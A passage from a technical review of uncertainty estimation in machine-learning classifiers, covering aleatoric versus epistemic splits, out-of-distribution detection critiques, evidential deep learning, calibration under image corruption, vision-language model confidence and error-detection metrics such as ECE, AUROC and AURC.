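The usual approach splits the total entropy of an ensemble into the average entropy of its members (aleatoric) and their mutual information (epistemic). Evidential models allow the same split because the Dirichlet distribution they predict also describes a spread of possible class probabilities.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether the two parts measure different things. They reimplemented 19 methods and evaluated them on 13 tasks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10. One method proved impractical on ImageNet, so they ran the other 18 there, each with the same type of pretrained network and five random seeds. Twelve of the methods produce a spread of class probabilities that can be split into the two parts.

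The researchers ranked the test images by each part and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in the ImageNet training data, but Mucsányi and his co-authors estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. So even if a noise test plots mutual information instead of total entropy, a rise in the curve is weak evidence that the model has detected unfamiliarity rather than ambiguity.

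They then tested each kind of uncertainty against an outside standard. For aleatoric uncertainty, they used how much people disagreed when labelling the same image. Nearly all methods' estimates had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with this disagreement. For epistemic uncertainty, they mixed clean photographs with an equal number of corrupted ones from ImageNet-C, at the second of five intensities, and measured how well each method separated the two groups. The lowest AUROC was 0.675.

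The epistemic test is also a kind of noise test, with the same ambiguity. The corruption lowered accuracy by 27 percent, so many of the photographs had probably lost information about their class. A method that measured only aleatoric uncertainty would also have given them higher scores. The human labels are a clearer standard because they reflect how ambiguous the unaltered photographs are.

The best method in the epistemic test used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training classes, adjusted for how the features normally vary. It did best partly because it was tuned on corruptions of the same intensity, and it lost its advantage at the next intensity. But the distance was unrelated to human disagreement, as a purely epistemic measure should be. When it was paired with the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax network, the two had a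 rank correlation of only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues consider such pairs more promising than splitting one method's output.

Evidential deep learning ranked first of the 18 methods at predicting human disagreement and eleventh at detecting corruption, which is surprising because its u is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty. However, these rankings don't describe u itself, because the researchers tried up to fourteen ways of turning each method's output into a single number and reported the best one for each task.

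All of these networks had also trained on a very large dataset, which should leave little epistemic uncertainty about ordinary photographs. The two kinds of uncertainty might be easier to separate in a model trained on a few hundred photographs of birds.

### The "wrong questions" argument

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on known classes can't be expected to recognise OOD inputs, and that better formulas won't change this. Softmax uncertainty measures uncertainty about which known label to choose, while distances between features measure whether an input's features are unusual for the network. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

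They found errors in both directions. ImageNet photographs that show several objects have high label uncertainty although they are in-distribution, and uncertainty scores separated them from unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Photographs of striped textures belong to no ImageNet class, but the scores separated them from ordinary photographs about as well as chance. Distances also failed when a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, because its training had never required it to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

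Li and colleagues give a reason to doubt that noise should raise epistemic uncertainty, even though this kind should be high where the model has no data. They argue that it is uncertainty about the model's parameters or about the label. It therefore shrinks as in-distribution data accumulate and the parameters become certain, even though the model can still receive foreign inputs. They tested this with a linear classifier on top of a fixed network, using a Laplace approximation to estimate how uncertain the trained weights were. With more training data, the uncertainty about the weights shrank and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection got worse, approaching the performance of a model with no uncertainty about its weights.

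The same problem arises with noise in the one-feature example. With unlimited clean data, every ensemble member would learn the rule sigmoid(2x). The members would agree on every input, so their mutual information would be zero at any noise level, even where the rule is badly overconfident.

How far this argument applies depends on whether the data determine the model's behaviour on all inputs. They do for a linear classifier with a few weights, but a large network can fit the training data in many ways, and the resulting versions may still disagree about inputs unlike the training data. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) makes explicit the assumption that the plausible models come to agree on in-distribution inputs while continuing to disagree on OOD ones. Epistemic uncertainty behaves as people want only if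 this assumption holds, but nothing guarantees the disagreement on OOD inputs. The earlier results on ReLU networks show that ensemble members can all be confident far from the data.

Li and colleagues would prefer models to handle noisy images rather than flag them. Designers build networks and choose training data to keep predictions the same under small changes in appearance, which makes those predictions a poor signal of such changes. Training for uncertainty can also reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about unrelated images, its accuracy on covariate-shifted images fell by more than 10 percent. A similar method could improve the density curves in a noise test while making the model worse at classifying noisy samples.

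For Gaussian noise, we can even work out the answer to the question that Li and colleagues think detectors should address. Suppose that half of the inputs are clean, with d independent, normally distributed features of variance 1, and that the other half have added noise of level σ. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an input x is noisy are

σ²‖x‖² / (2(1 + σ²)) − (d/2) log(1 + σ²)

The formula depends on x only through its length, ‖x‖. With 1,024 features and σ = 1, the odds are even at a length of about 37.7, between the typical 32 for clean inputs and 45.3 for noisy ones. The best possible noise detector in this setting is therefore the norm detector described earlier, which contains no information about birds. Perfect noise detection is the wrong target for a test meant to show whether a classifier is uncertain when it may be wrong.

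### Replies that keep OOD detection as a proxy

Two later papers take the criticism seriously but continue to use OOD detection. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, treat OOD detection as one of several tasks that need different uncertainty measures. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, they compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty. For an ensemble, mutual information detected images from three other datasets with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.87. A measure that counts disagreement only when members favour different classes scored 0.76 to 0.78.

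The two versions of "epistemic" uncertainty can also respond differently to noise. If one member gives two classes probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.6, 0.4), mutual information is 0.06, but the second version is zero because both members choose the same class. Mild noise that changes only the members' confidence could therefore raise mutual information and leave the second version at zero.

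Hofman and colleagues cite Li and colleagues and caution that OOD results depend on how researchers construct the foreign examples, including whether the changes are natural or synthetic. They also prove that the best order for rejecting doubtful predictions is by expected loss, which the model estimates with its *total* uncertainty. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is therefore less important for avoiding errors on noisy bird photos, provided the total is accurate, but someone deciding whether to repair the camera or collect more training data still needs to know the cause.

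*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) argues that epistemic uncertainty should grow when inputs are corrupted, because the model becomes less able to give accurate probabilities. The paper's model outputs a credal set, a set of plausible class probabilities instead of a single prediction, and a larger set means more epistemic uncertainty. As accuracy fell on corrupted images of blood cells, the sets from earlier methods grew only slightly, while those from the paper's model grew substantially.

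Their method compares each test image with the training images. Every training image contributes a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how similar its features are, and the total weight e(x) serves as the amount of evidence. With p̂ as the class shares among the similar images, the set contains every p for which

KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α) / e(x)

KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With the setting α at 0.95, the limit is 0.0005 if the image has the equivalent of 100 close matches in the training data, and 0.05 if it has the equivalent of one. "Evidence" here means a weighted count of training examples, whereas in evidential deep learning it refers to network outputs.

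Löhr and colleagues also test OOD detection, but they don't claim to resolve the problem that Li and colleagues describe. They argue that explicitly comparing an input with the training data comes closer to addressing the right question than measuring disagreement among models. This comparison avoids the problem of shrinking uncertainty, because more cat pictures add little evidence near an input with very different features. But it can't help if the network gives dogs and cats the same features. Like a Gaussian process, the method also necessarily becomes less certain whenever noise moves the features far enough, even if the class is still easy to recognise.

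### Theoretical objections to evidential learning

Evidential models are meant to report epistemic uncertainty directly, without an ensemble. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) questions whether a network can learn to do this from ordinary labels. Labels are evidence about the class probabilities, but they don't provide a true value of epistemic uncertainty to learn from, because that uncertainty isn't a property of the data. Most methods also have settings that directly change how much epistemic uncertainty the model reports, so the reported amount is largely arbitrary.

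Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs by Bengs and his co-authors but reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They showed that several common evidential losses are equivalent. Each loss rewards accurate predictions and adds a penalty, with weight λ, that pulls the Dirichlet distribution towards the flat one in which every α is 1. If training succeeds perfectly with unlimited data, the parameters for an input x become

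αₖ = 1 + ηₖ(x) / λ

where ηₖ(x) is the true probability of class k. These probabilities sum to one, so the total strength is K + 1/λ and the uncertainty mass is

u = K / (K + 1/λ)

For ten classes, this formula gives u = 0.09 if λ = 0.01 and u = 0.5 if λ = 0.1, regardless of the number of training samples. It also doesn't depend on x, so a perfectly trained model would give the same u to every in-distribution input, whether clear or ambiguous.

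If two classes are equally likely for a given input, the correct aleatoric uncertainty with unlimited data is 0.69 and the correct epistemic uncertainty is zero.

| λ | Target α | u | Average entropy ("aleatoric") | Mutual information ("epistemic") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | (6, 6) | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | (51, 51) | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.005 |

Both parts change with λ, even though the data are the same. Experiments by Shen and colleagues agreed with the theory. When they trained evidential models on more data, test accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

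The formula for u doesn't apply exactly to trusted multi-view models. Shen and colleagues extend their argument to the 2018 loss by Sensoy and colleagues, but without a simple formula. They also write the loss's penalty as if it applied to all evidence. In the version described earlier, the penalty applies only to evidence for wrong classes, so the loss on a clearly labelled sample can always fall further if the network adds evidence for the correct class. As a result, u has no fixed target and depends partly on when training stops, which makes it no better as a measure of missing knowledge.

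Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, also found problems with training, including whether it converges and whether the data determine a unique answer. They conclude that the resulting epistemic uncertainty is relative rather than absolute. The noise test could still be defended, because it only requires comparing uncertainty on clean and noisy inputs.

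The main defence of evidential models is practical, since they need only one network and often detect OOD inputs well. Shen and colleagues accept that they can be useful for this. They explain the success by comparing evidential learning to an existing type of OOD detector, which trains a network to give a high total output for familiar inputs and a low one for unfamiliar inputs. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a smaller λ always improved detection, probably because it raises the total output for familiar inputs. One of their four OOD collections consisted of corrupted versions of the known images, so they too counted noisy samples as OOD.

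Shen and colleagues propose a remedy that again uses several models. They train networks on different random subsets of the data, then train a single evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. In their experiments, this network's epistemic uncertainty did shrink with more data, and the method was among the best at detecting both OOD inputs and errors. Training the extra networks requires more computation.

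For a standard evidential model, a rise in u under noise means that total evidence has fallen. The rise may be a useful warning, but its size doesn't measure how much the model has yet to learn. If noise removed all the evidence in two ten-class models, one with λ = 0.01 and the other with λ = 0.1, u could rise from 0.09 to 1 in the first but from 0.5 to 1 in the second. If researchers retrained the models on plenty of noisy samples, the formula would give noisy inputs the same u as clean ones, even when the noise had completely hidden the class.

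## Whether uncertainty rises by the right amount

A model can pass the noise test and still be badly overconfident, because the test shows only whether uncertainty goes up. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, tested an ordinary 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. When they blurred the test photographs at the highest of five intensities, the entropy of the network's predictions separated blurred from clean photographs with an AUROC of 0.92. Density curves for the two groups would look like a clear success. But although the network became less confident, its accuracy fell much faster. Over 16 kinds of damage, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 4.6 percentage points on clean photographs to 9.8 at the lowest intensity and 31.5 at the highest.

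The rule that combines 1,024 weak clues about two bird species behaved similarly. Its uncertainty tripled between σ = 1 and σ = 3, but its error rate rose more than tenfold.

If noise lowers accuracy from 90 percent to 50 percent, average confidence should also fall from 90 percent to 50 percent. Anyone who runs the noise test can check this, because the noisy samples keep their labels.

### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

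The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins of similar confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 95 percent and an accuracy of 90 percent, and the other 40 have a confidence of 70 percent and an accuracy of 50. The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 percentage points.

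The measured expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins and the number of samples. In the usual test on ten bird species, about 60 birds receive noise. If a model's predictions for them were spread evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold six birds. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, each bin's accuracy would differ from its confidence by chance, and the measured ECE would be about 13 points on average.

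ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. This matters for evidential models because they can be severely underconfident, as the averaging model was on the Handwritten digits. If noise lowered that model's accuracy without changing its confidence, its ECE would improve until its accuracy fell to the level of its confidence.

A model can have a low ECE without distinguishing between inputs. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model that predicts the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

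Two other measures avoid that problem because they are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability p(yᵢ) that the model gave to the correct label of sample i, while the Brier score compares all the class probabilities with the label:

NLL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ)

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

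Here yᵢₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Some papers also divide the Brier score by the number of classes.

When a model gives the correct class a very small probability, the exact value affects NLL much more than the Brier score. With two classes, lowering that probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the sample's NLL from 4.6 to 9.2, but its Brier score only from 1.96 to 2.00. A few extreme mistakes can therefore dominate NLL.

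Both scores also get worse when the task gets harder, even if the model's uncertainty is exactly right. A model that correctly gives two classes probabilities of 90 and 10 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.18. If noise leaves the classes equally likely and the model correctly reports 50 percent for each, its score is 0.50. To find out how much of a rise comes from bad calibration, researchers can split the Brier score into three parts:

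Brier = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

"Uncertainty" here means how much the labels vary, resolution is how well the predictions separate cases with different outcomes, and reliability is the calibration error. In a noise test, resolution should fall as the noise removes information, but a well-calibrated model's reliability term would stay near zero.

These measures need probabilities, and the evidential uncertainty mass u is not a probability of error. Researchers who use these measures have to choose either the mean class probabilities or 1 − u as the model's confidence, and the two can give different results for the same predictions.

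### Image classifiers under corruption

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of how well different methods stay calibrated when data shift. They tested ordinary softmax networks, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight, and Monte Carlo dropout, the repeated passes with randomly disabled units that Gal and Ghahramani used on a rotated digit. They also tested variational inference and dropout on the last layer alone.

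Besides the 80 damaged versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, the study used rotated and shifted digits, newsgroup posts, bacterial DNA sequences, and 37 million online advertisements. In the advertisements, a growing share of the categories was replaced with random ones.

Calibration got worse with shift for every method, and good calibration on ordinary test data was a poor guide to calibration on shifted data. The clearest case was temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits z by a constant T before the softmax:

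p = softmax(z / T)

In temperature scaling, researchers choose a constant, T, using held-out clean data. A value above 1 makes the probabilities more even and a value below 1 makes them more extreme, but the predicted class stays the same. The method worked well on clean and mildly damaged images, but calibration error grew considerably with stronger damage. The same T can't fit both conditions, because a correction that removes a 5-point gap between confidence and accuracy on clean photographs is far too weak when the gap is 30 points. On the advertisements, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score under shift than no correction.

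Ensembles did best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage was probably not due to size. But variational inference beat them on digits, though it was hard to train on larger problems. Dropout also had a better Brier score than ensembles on the advertisements once more than 60 percent of the categories were random.

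Krishnan and Tickoo used the saved predictions from this study to measure how well entropy separates clean photographs from strongly blurred ones, so the result of a noise test can be compared with the calibration of the same models. The ECE figures in the table are upper quartiles from Ovadia and colleagues, in percent, so a quarter of the 80 damaged test sets had a larger error.

| Method | CIFAR-10: AUROC, blurred or clean | CIFAR-10: ECE | ImageNet: AUROC, blurred or clean | ImageNet: ECE |
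|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.92 | 28.8 | 0.93 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.93 | 18.0 | 0.94 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.88 | 17.4 | 0.96 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble | 0.91 | 11.0 | 0.95 | 5.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network detects blur slightly better than the ensemble, although its calibration error is more than twice as large. On ImageNet, the ordinary network is worst on both measures, but dropout detects blur best and has about twice the ensemble's calibration error. The comparison is imperfect because the AUROC covers one kind of damage and the ECE covers 16. Still, anyone who wanted good calibration and chose the method with the most widely separated density curves would choose wrongly on both datasets.

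Krishnan and Tickoo also tried training for the right amount of uncertainty by adding a term to the loss that penalises a network for being certain when it is wrong or uncertain when it is right. This reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's ECE at the highest intensity from 31.5 to 23.2 percent, which is still a large error.

A more recent study by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, better represents current classifiers. They trained 420 models on eight tasks that included animal photographs, mammograms and tissue slides. They then tested the models on shifts that happen in practice, such as a new scanner, hospital or region, because findings from artificial damage don't always hold for natural shifts.

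Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks already trained on broad image collections, such as CLIP) were consistently better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. A further comparison suggested that this was because of the earlier training rather than the models' size. Ensembles of three models also improved calibration, and ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results overall.

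Roschewitz and colleagues also improved temperature scaling under shift by adding unrelated photographs of textures to the held-out data, about one for every ten ordinary images. The method then did at least as well as one designed for shifted data. For ensembles, however, the textures often made calibration worse, and applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked better.

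Improving calibration under shift often made it worse on ordinary data. For example, suppose a model is 95 percent confident about everything and is right 95 percent of the time on clean images but 75 percent on noisy ones. The gap between its confidence and accuracy is 0 points on clean images and 20 on noisy ones. If a correction lowers confidence to 85 percent everywhere, both gaps become 10 points. The model is now much better calibrated on noisy data, though its uncertainty still doesn't respond to noise.

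Methods meant to capture more uncertainty don't always do so. In *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts*, Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert (2024) trained networks to outline kidneys and tumours in three-dimensional scans, then filled randomly placed rectangles in the test scans with zeros. On these corrupted scans, Monte Carlo dropout was less uncertain than a single pass through a plain network. The most uncertain method used 20 networks saved at different stages of one long, deliberately noisy training run. It was also the only method that stayed well calibrated.

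The same researchers got a different ranking on blurred brain scans of the hippocampus. There dropout was among the most uncertain methods, while an ensemble of 20 networks remained confident in wrong outlines. Part of the difference may come from the dropout rate, which was 5 percent of units at test time on the kidney scans but 20 percent on the brain scans. Javanbakhat and colleagues found that higher rates make the passes disagree more. The test sets, with only 59 kidney scans and 25 brain scans, are too small to establish which method is best, but the results show that the same method can be too confident under one kind of damage and comparatively cautious under another.

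### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words. Researchers can measure a model's confidence in its answer by asking it to state a percentage, or by averaging the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens (words or parts of words). Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that either number can stay nearly constant while accuracy falls sharply.

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. They added Gaussian noise, blur or JPEG compression to the images at five intensities and asked the models to state their confidence. On 36 easy questions, all three models' average confidence was higher than their accuracy at every intensity, and the gap widened most visibly with Gaussian noise. On 29 deliberately hard questions,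 the gap widened with all three kinds of damage.

The models sometimes declined to answer questions about the worst images, and the researchers excluded those cases when calculating accuracy and ECE. GPT-4 Vision declined much more often than the other two models on blurred images and had the lowest ECE on them. Declining is a sensible way to express uncertainty, but calibration measures include only the answers a model gives.

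*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares stated confidence with token probability, which was possible because the models were open. The main test used Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, on 100 photographs of food with four possible answers each. Compression, blur, glare and tilting had little effect on accuracy. In the darkest setting, which kept 15 percent of the brightness and added Gaussian noise, accuracy fell from 99 to 22 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Stated confidence fell by 2.9 percentage points and token probability by 5.7. Because both fell, the model would technically pass a noise test based only on whether average confidence drops.

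Temperature scaling made this failure worse, increasing the ECE in the darkest condition from 65.0 to 75.6 percent, although it nearly eliminated the ECE in most conditions. The model was slightly underconfident on clean photographs, so the fitted temperature was 0.5, which raises confidence.

Other open models have the same problem under different kinds of stress. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four models on blurred or cropped images combined with misleading retrieved text. It reports that their accuracy fell from between 92.5 and 94.2 percent on clean inputs to between 41.3 and 59.9 percent, with ECEs of 15.6 to 30.3 percent. Some models' confidence may be unable to change much as inputs get worse. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a token-based confidence of about 0.999 throughout a standard set of questions, although on yes-or-no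 questions this measure partly reflects how fluent the answer is.

Uncertainty can even fall as the input gets worse. *BEiTScore++* (2026) presents a model that rates how well a caption fits an image and gives an interval around each rating. The intervals widened under moderate damage but narrowed at the strongest blur.

Some developers now train models to respond to damage. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, first showed that confidence stayed almost constant while accuracy dropped sharply as they added noise to the important parts of an image. They then trained a model on pairs of clean and noisy images, with a reward of the form

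α tanh(β ΔC) ± C

where ΔC is the difference in confidence between the two images and C is the normalised confidence on the clean one. The second term is positive if the clean answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The first term rewards a large difference in confidence *whether or not the noise made the model wrong*. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly requires confidence to fall further as the damage becomes more severe.

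Training a model to lower its confidence on noisy images may make it more useful, but it also makes the noise test less informative, because the model should pass a test for that behavior. Passing doesn't show whether the drop in confidence matches the loss of accuracy, and that can't be determined from the severity of the damage or the size of ΔC.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, measure the two separately. They damage an image, a question or both, and compare the uncertainty U before and after. Their first measure is the share of samples for which uncertainty rises:

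URR = (1/n) Σ 1[U(damaged) > U(clean)]

URR applies the noise test to individual samples. A score that depends on randomly sampled answers can also rise when the same clean input is run again, so URR is compared with the rate at which the score rises from one half of the answers to the other for the same input.

The second measure is the correlation between the *change* in uncertainty and a variable H, which is 1 if the model was right before the damage and wrong after it, and 0 otherwise:

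HCC = corr(ΔU, H)

If a score rose by about the same amount on every damaged image, its URR would be 1 but its HCC would be near zero. Across nine models, Wang and colleagues found that changes in uncertainty were only weakly related to new errors.

The scores were often much better at detecting unclear inputs. One example is semantic entropy, the entropy of a model's sampled answers after grouping them by meaning. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it separated unclear photographs taken by blind users from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.81. But some scores that seem to detect unclear inputs well may partly measure answer length. If a model writes longer answers about blurry photographs, a score that depends on length will detect blur even if it doesn't measure uncertainty.

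### Measuring error detection

A model can be well calibrated even if its uncertainty doesn't help find its mistakes. On the clean food photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B almost always stated a confidence close to 90 percent and was right 99 percent of the time. Its ECE was therefore fairly low, but its confidence varied too little to separate the few wrong answers from the right ones.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that four research fields share the aim of catching a classifier's failures, but each uses its own measures and baselines. It recommends measuring failure detection directly instead of through a related task. It also objects to tests that assume failures come only from unfamiliar classes, because in most applications shifts that preserve the label cause failures too. A noisy sample that the classifier gets wrong is a failure of this kind.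 A noise test that labels every noisy sample as a positive, including those the classifier gets right, measures noise detection instead of failure detection.

For error detection, AUROC treats wrong predictions as the positives and right ones as the negatives:

AUROC = P(U_wrong > U_right) + ½ P(U_wrong = U_right)

AUROC is the chance that a random wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a random right one, with ties counting half. For Qwen2-VL-2B on moderately dark photographs, where accuracy was 92 percent, AUROC was 0.92 for token probability and 0.61 for stated confidence. In the darkest photographs, the AUROC of token probability fell to 0.62, with a 95 percent interval of 0.48 to 0.75, so token probability may have been no better than chance (0.5).

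AUROC is unreliable when a model makes few errors. Ferdous also reports an AUROC of 0.92 for token probability on clean photographs, but the model got 99 of the 100 photographs right, so that figure compares a single wrong answer with the 99 correct ones. AUROC also depends only on the order of the uncertainties, not their size. If a model divided all its uncertainties by 100, it would become far too confident but keep the same AUROC.

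In this literature, AUROC can measure either classification or error detection, and the two are easy to confuse. The AUROCs in Han and colleagues' main results table are above 0.95 on all six datasets, but they measure how well the class probabilities separate the classes. They don't show whether u is higher for wrong predictions.

The false positive rate at 95 percent (FPR95), applied to errors, is the share of correct predictions that a system flags when its threshold catches 95 percent of the errors. A random score gets 95 percent. The measure suits a system that must catch nearly every mistake, but it depends heavily on the few errors with the lowest uncertainty. Han and colleagues' model gets about 11 of the 120 clean test birds wrong, so catching at least 95 percent of the errors means catching all of them, and the error with the lowest uncertainty sets the threshold.

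A risk-coverage curve shows what happens at every threshold. Coverage c is the share of predictions that the system accepts, starting with the least uncertain, and the risk r(c) is the error rate among them. The area under the curve summarises it:

AURC = ∫ r(c) dc, for c from 0 to 1

A lower AURC is better. If the uncertainty scores are random, the expected AURC equals the overall error rate, so AURC depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how well its uncertainty ranks the errors.

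The AURC also gives very large weight to errors with low uncertainty. Once the system accepts a wrong prediction, the error stays in the calculation at all higher coverages, and at low coverage it is divided by a small number of accepted predictions. An error that enters at 1 percent coverage therefore adds −log(0.01) = 4.6 units to the area, compared with 0.69 for one that enters at 50 percent. In 2024, Jeremias Traub and colleagues proposed a correction, the area under the *generalised* risk-coverage curve:

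AUGRC = ∫ c · r(c) dc, for c from 0 to 1

The product c · r(c) is the share of *all* predictions that the system accepts and gets wrong. The same two errors now add 0.99 and 0.50 units, so the earlier one counts about twice as much as the later one, instead of almost seven times as much. A random score has an AUGRC of half the error rate. Like the AURC, the AUGRC depends on accuracy and doesn't measure whether the stated probabilities are the right size.

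In 2021, Han and colleagues plotted density curves and also the accuracy of predictions below each uncertainty threshold. Accuracy rose as the threshold became stricter. Unlike the density curves, this plot links uncertainty to errors. But its horizontal axis shows u rather than coverage, so it doesn't show how many predictions remain at each threshold. Because the scale of u differs between networks, a threshold of 0.2 might accept most of one model's predictions and almost none of another's.

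### A score that only detects noise

Even these measures can mislead if researchers apply them to clean and noisy samples together. Suppose a classifier gets 90 percent of 500 clean samples right and 50 percent of 500 noisy samples right. An uncertainty score ranks every noisy sample above every clean one, but orders the samples within each group at random. The score contains no information about which predictions are wrong beyond whether the experimenter added noise.

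As a noise detector the score is perfect, with an AUROC of 1. As an error detector it has an AUROC of 0.5 in each half. For the pooled set, count the right and wrong predictions:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 450 | 50 |
| Noisy | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 700 | 300 |

Pick a random wrong prediction and a random right one. The chance that the wrong one is noisy and the right one is clean is (250/300) × (450/700) = 0.536, and the score then ranks them correctly. The chance that both come from the same half is 0.405, and the score gets half of those pairs right. In the remaining pairs the wrong prediction is clean and the right one is noisy, so the score ranks them incorrectly. The AUROC is therefore

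0.536 + 0.405 / 2 = 0.74

A score can be better than the noise detector at finding errors at both noise levels and still have a lower pooled AUROC. Suppose a second score ignores noise but, in both halves, ranks a wrong prediction above a right one 70 percent of the time. If its values for right and wrong predictions have the same distributions in both halves, its pooled AUROC is 0.70, below the noise detector's.

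Stronger noise makes the noise detector look even better. If accuracy on the noisy half fell to 10 percent, its pooled AUROC would be 0.90. A smaller proportion of noisy samples lowers the AUROC. With the original accuracies but only 10 percent noisy samples, it would be 0.65. The experimenter chooses both the noise level and the proportion, so the same uncertainty score can appear weak or strong without any change to the model.

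The next table applies the other measures to the original example. The ECE values assume the model's confidence is about 90 percent on clean samples and 50 percent on noisy ones, with tiny random differences that determine the order. The last column shows a random ranking of the pooled set, with confidence close to 70 percent for every sample.

| Measure | Clean half | Noisy half | Pooled | Pooled, random ranking |
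|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC for errors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| FPR95 for errors | 95% | 95% | 81% | 95% |
| AURC | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| AUGRC | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The noise detector scores better than random on all four error-detection measures when the halves are pooled, even though it ranks errors randomly within each half. An accuracy-by-threshold curve has the same problem, because accuracy would rise from 70 to 90 percent as the threshold excluded the noisy samples.

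Pooling can also hide bad calibration. The model in the last column is 70 percent confident about everything, so its uncertainty doesn't respond to noise. It is 20 points underconfident on clean samples and 20 points overconfident on noisy ones, but its pooled ECE is zero because these errors cancel.

The pooled result is useful when the mixture of clean and noisy samples resembles real use, but most noise tests use an arbitrary mixture, such as Gaussian noise in half of the test samples. If half the images from a camera were this noisy, rejecting them would raise the system's accuracy from 70 to 90 percent, and a noise detector would be enough to do that. But the detector would not show which of the remaining answers a person should check.

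Researchers should report accuracy, average confidence, the AUROC for errors and the number of errors separately for each noise level. Comparing accuracy with average confidence shows whether uncertainty has risen by the right amount. The AUROC shows whether uncertainty identifies the wrong predictions, and the number of errors indicates how reliable the AUROC is. The noise detector's ECE of zero in each half shows that calibration alone is not enough, while the AUROC alone would not reveal that a model's confidence is far too high for every sample. For models with several views, researchers should report the same figures for each choice of noisy view, because the classifier relies on some views more than others.

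Small datasets limit how precise such a report can be. With 60 noisy birds and an accuracy of 50 percent, the standard error of the accuracy is about 6.5 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points between confidence and accuracy could easily be chance. Drawing fresh noise for the same birds many times would average out the effect of any one draw, but it would not add any birds. Repeating the whole experiment with different divisions into training and test data would help more, because it would put different birds in the test set.

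## Whether passing the noise test predicts behaviour on other inputs

A bird classifier that passes a careful noise test will also receive photographs taken in fog, photographs of species that were not in its training data, and photographs of species that had only a few training pictures. To learn whether passing the test predicts behaviour on these inputs, researchers have to test the same models on noise and on these inputs, and few have done so.

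### Noise and held-out classes in LUMA

LUMA, the benchmark by Bezirganyan and colleagues, comes closest. It has 50 classes, such as whales and telephones. Each sample combines a small picture, a recording of someone saying the class name, and a short text about the class written by a language model. Models train on 500 samples and are tested on 100 from each of 42 classes. The other eight classes, with 3,859 samples, serve only as unknowns. They come from the same collections as the known classes, so a model can't detect them by a different camera or recording style. Bezirganyan and colleagues note that unknowns from another dataset often make the task too easy.

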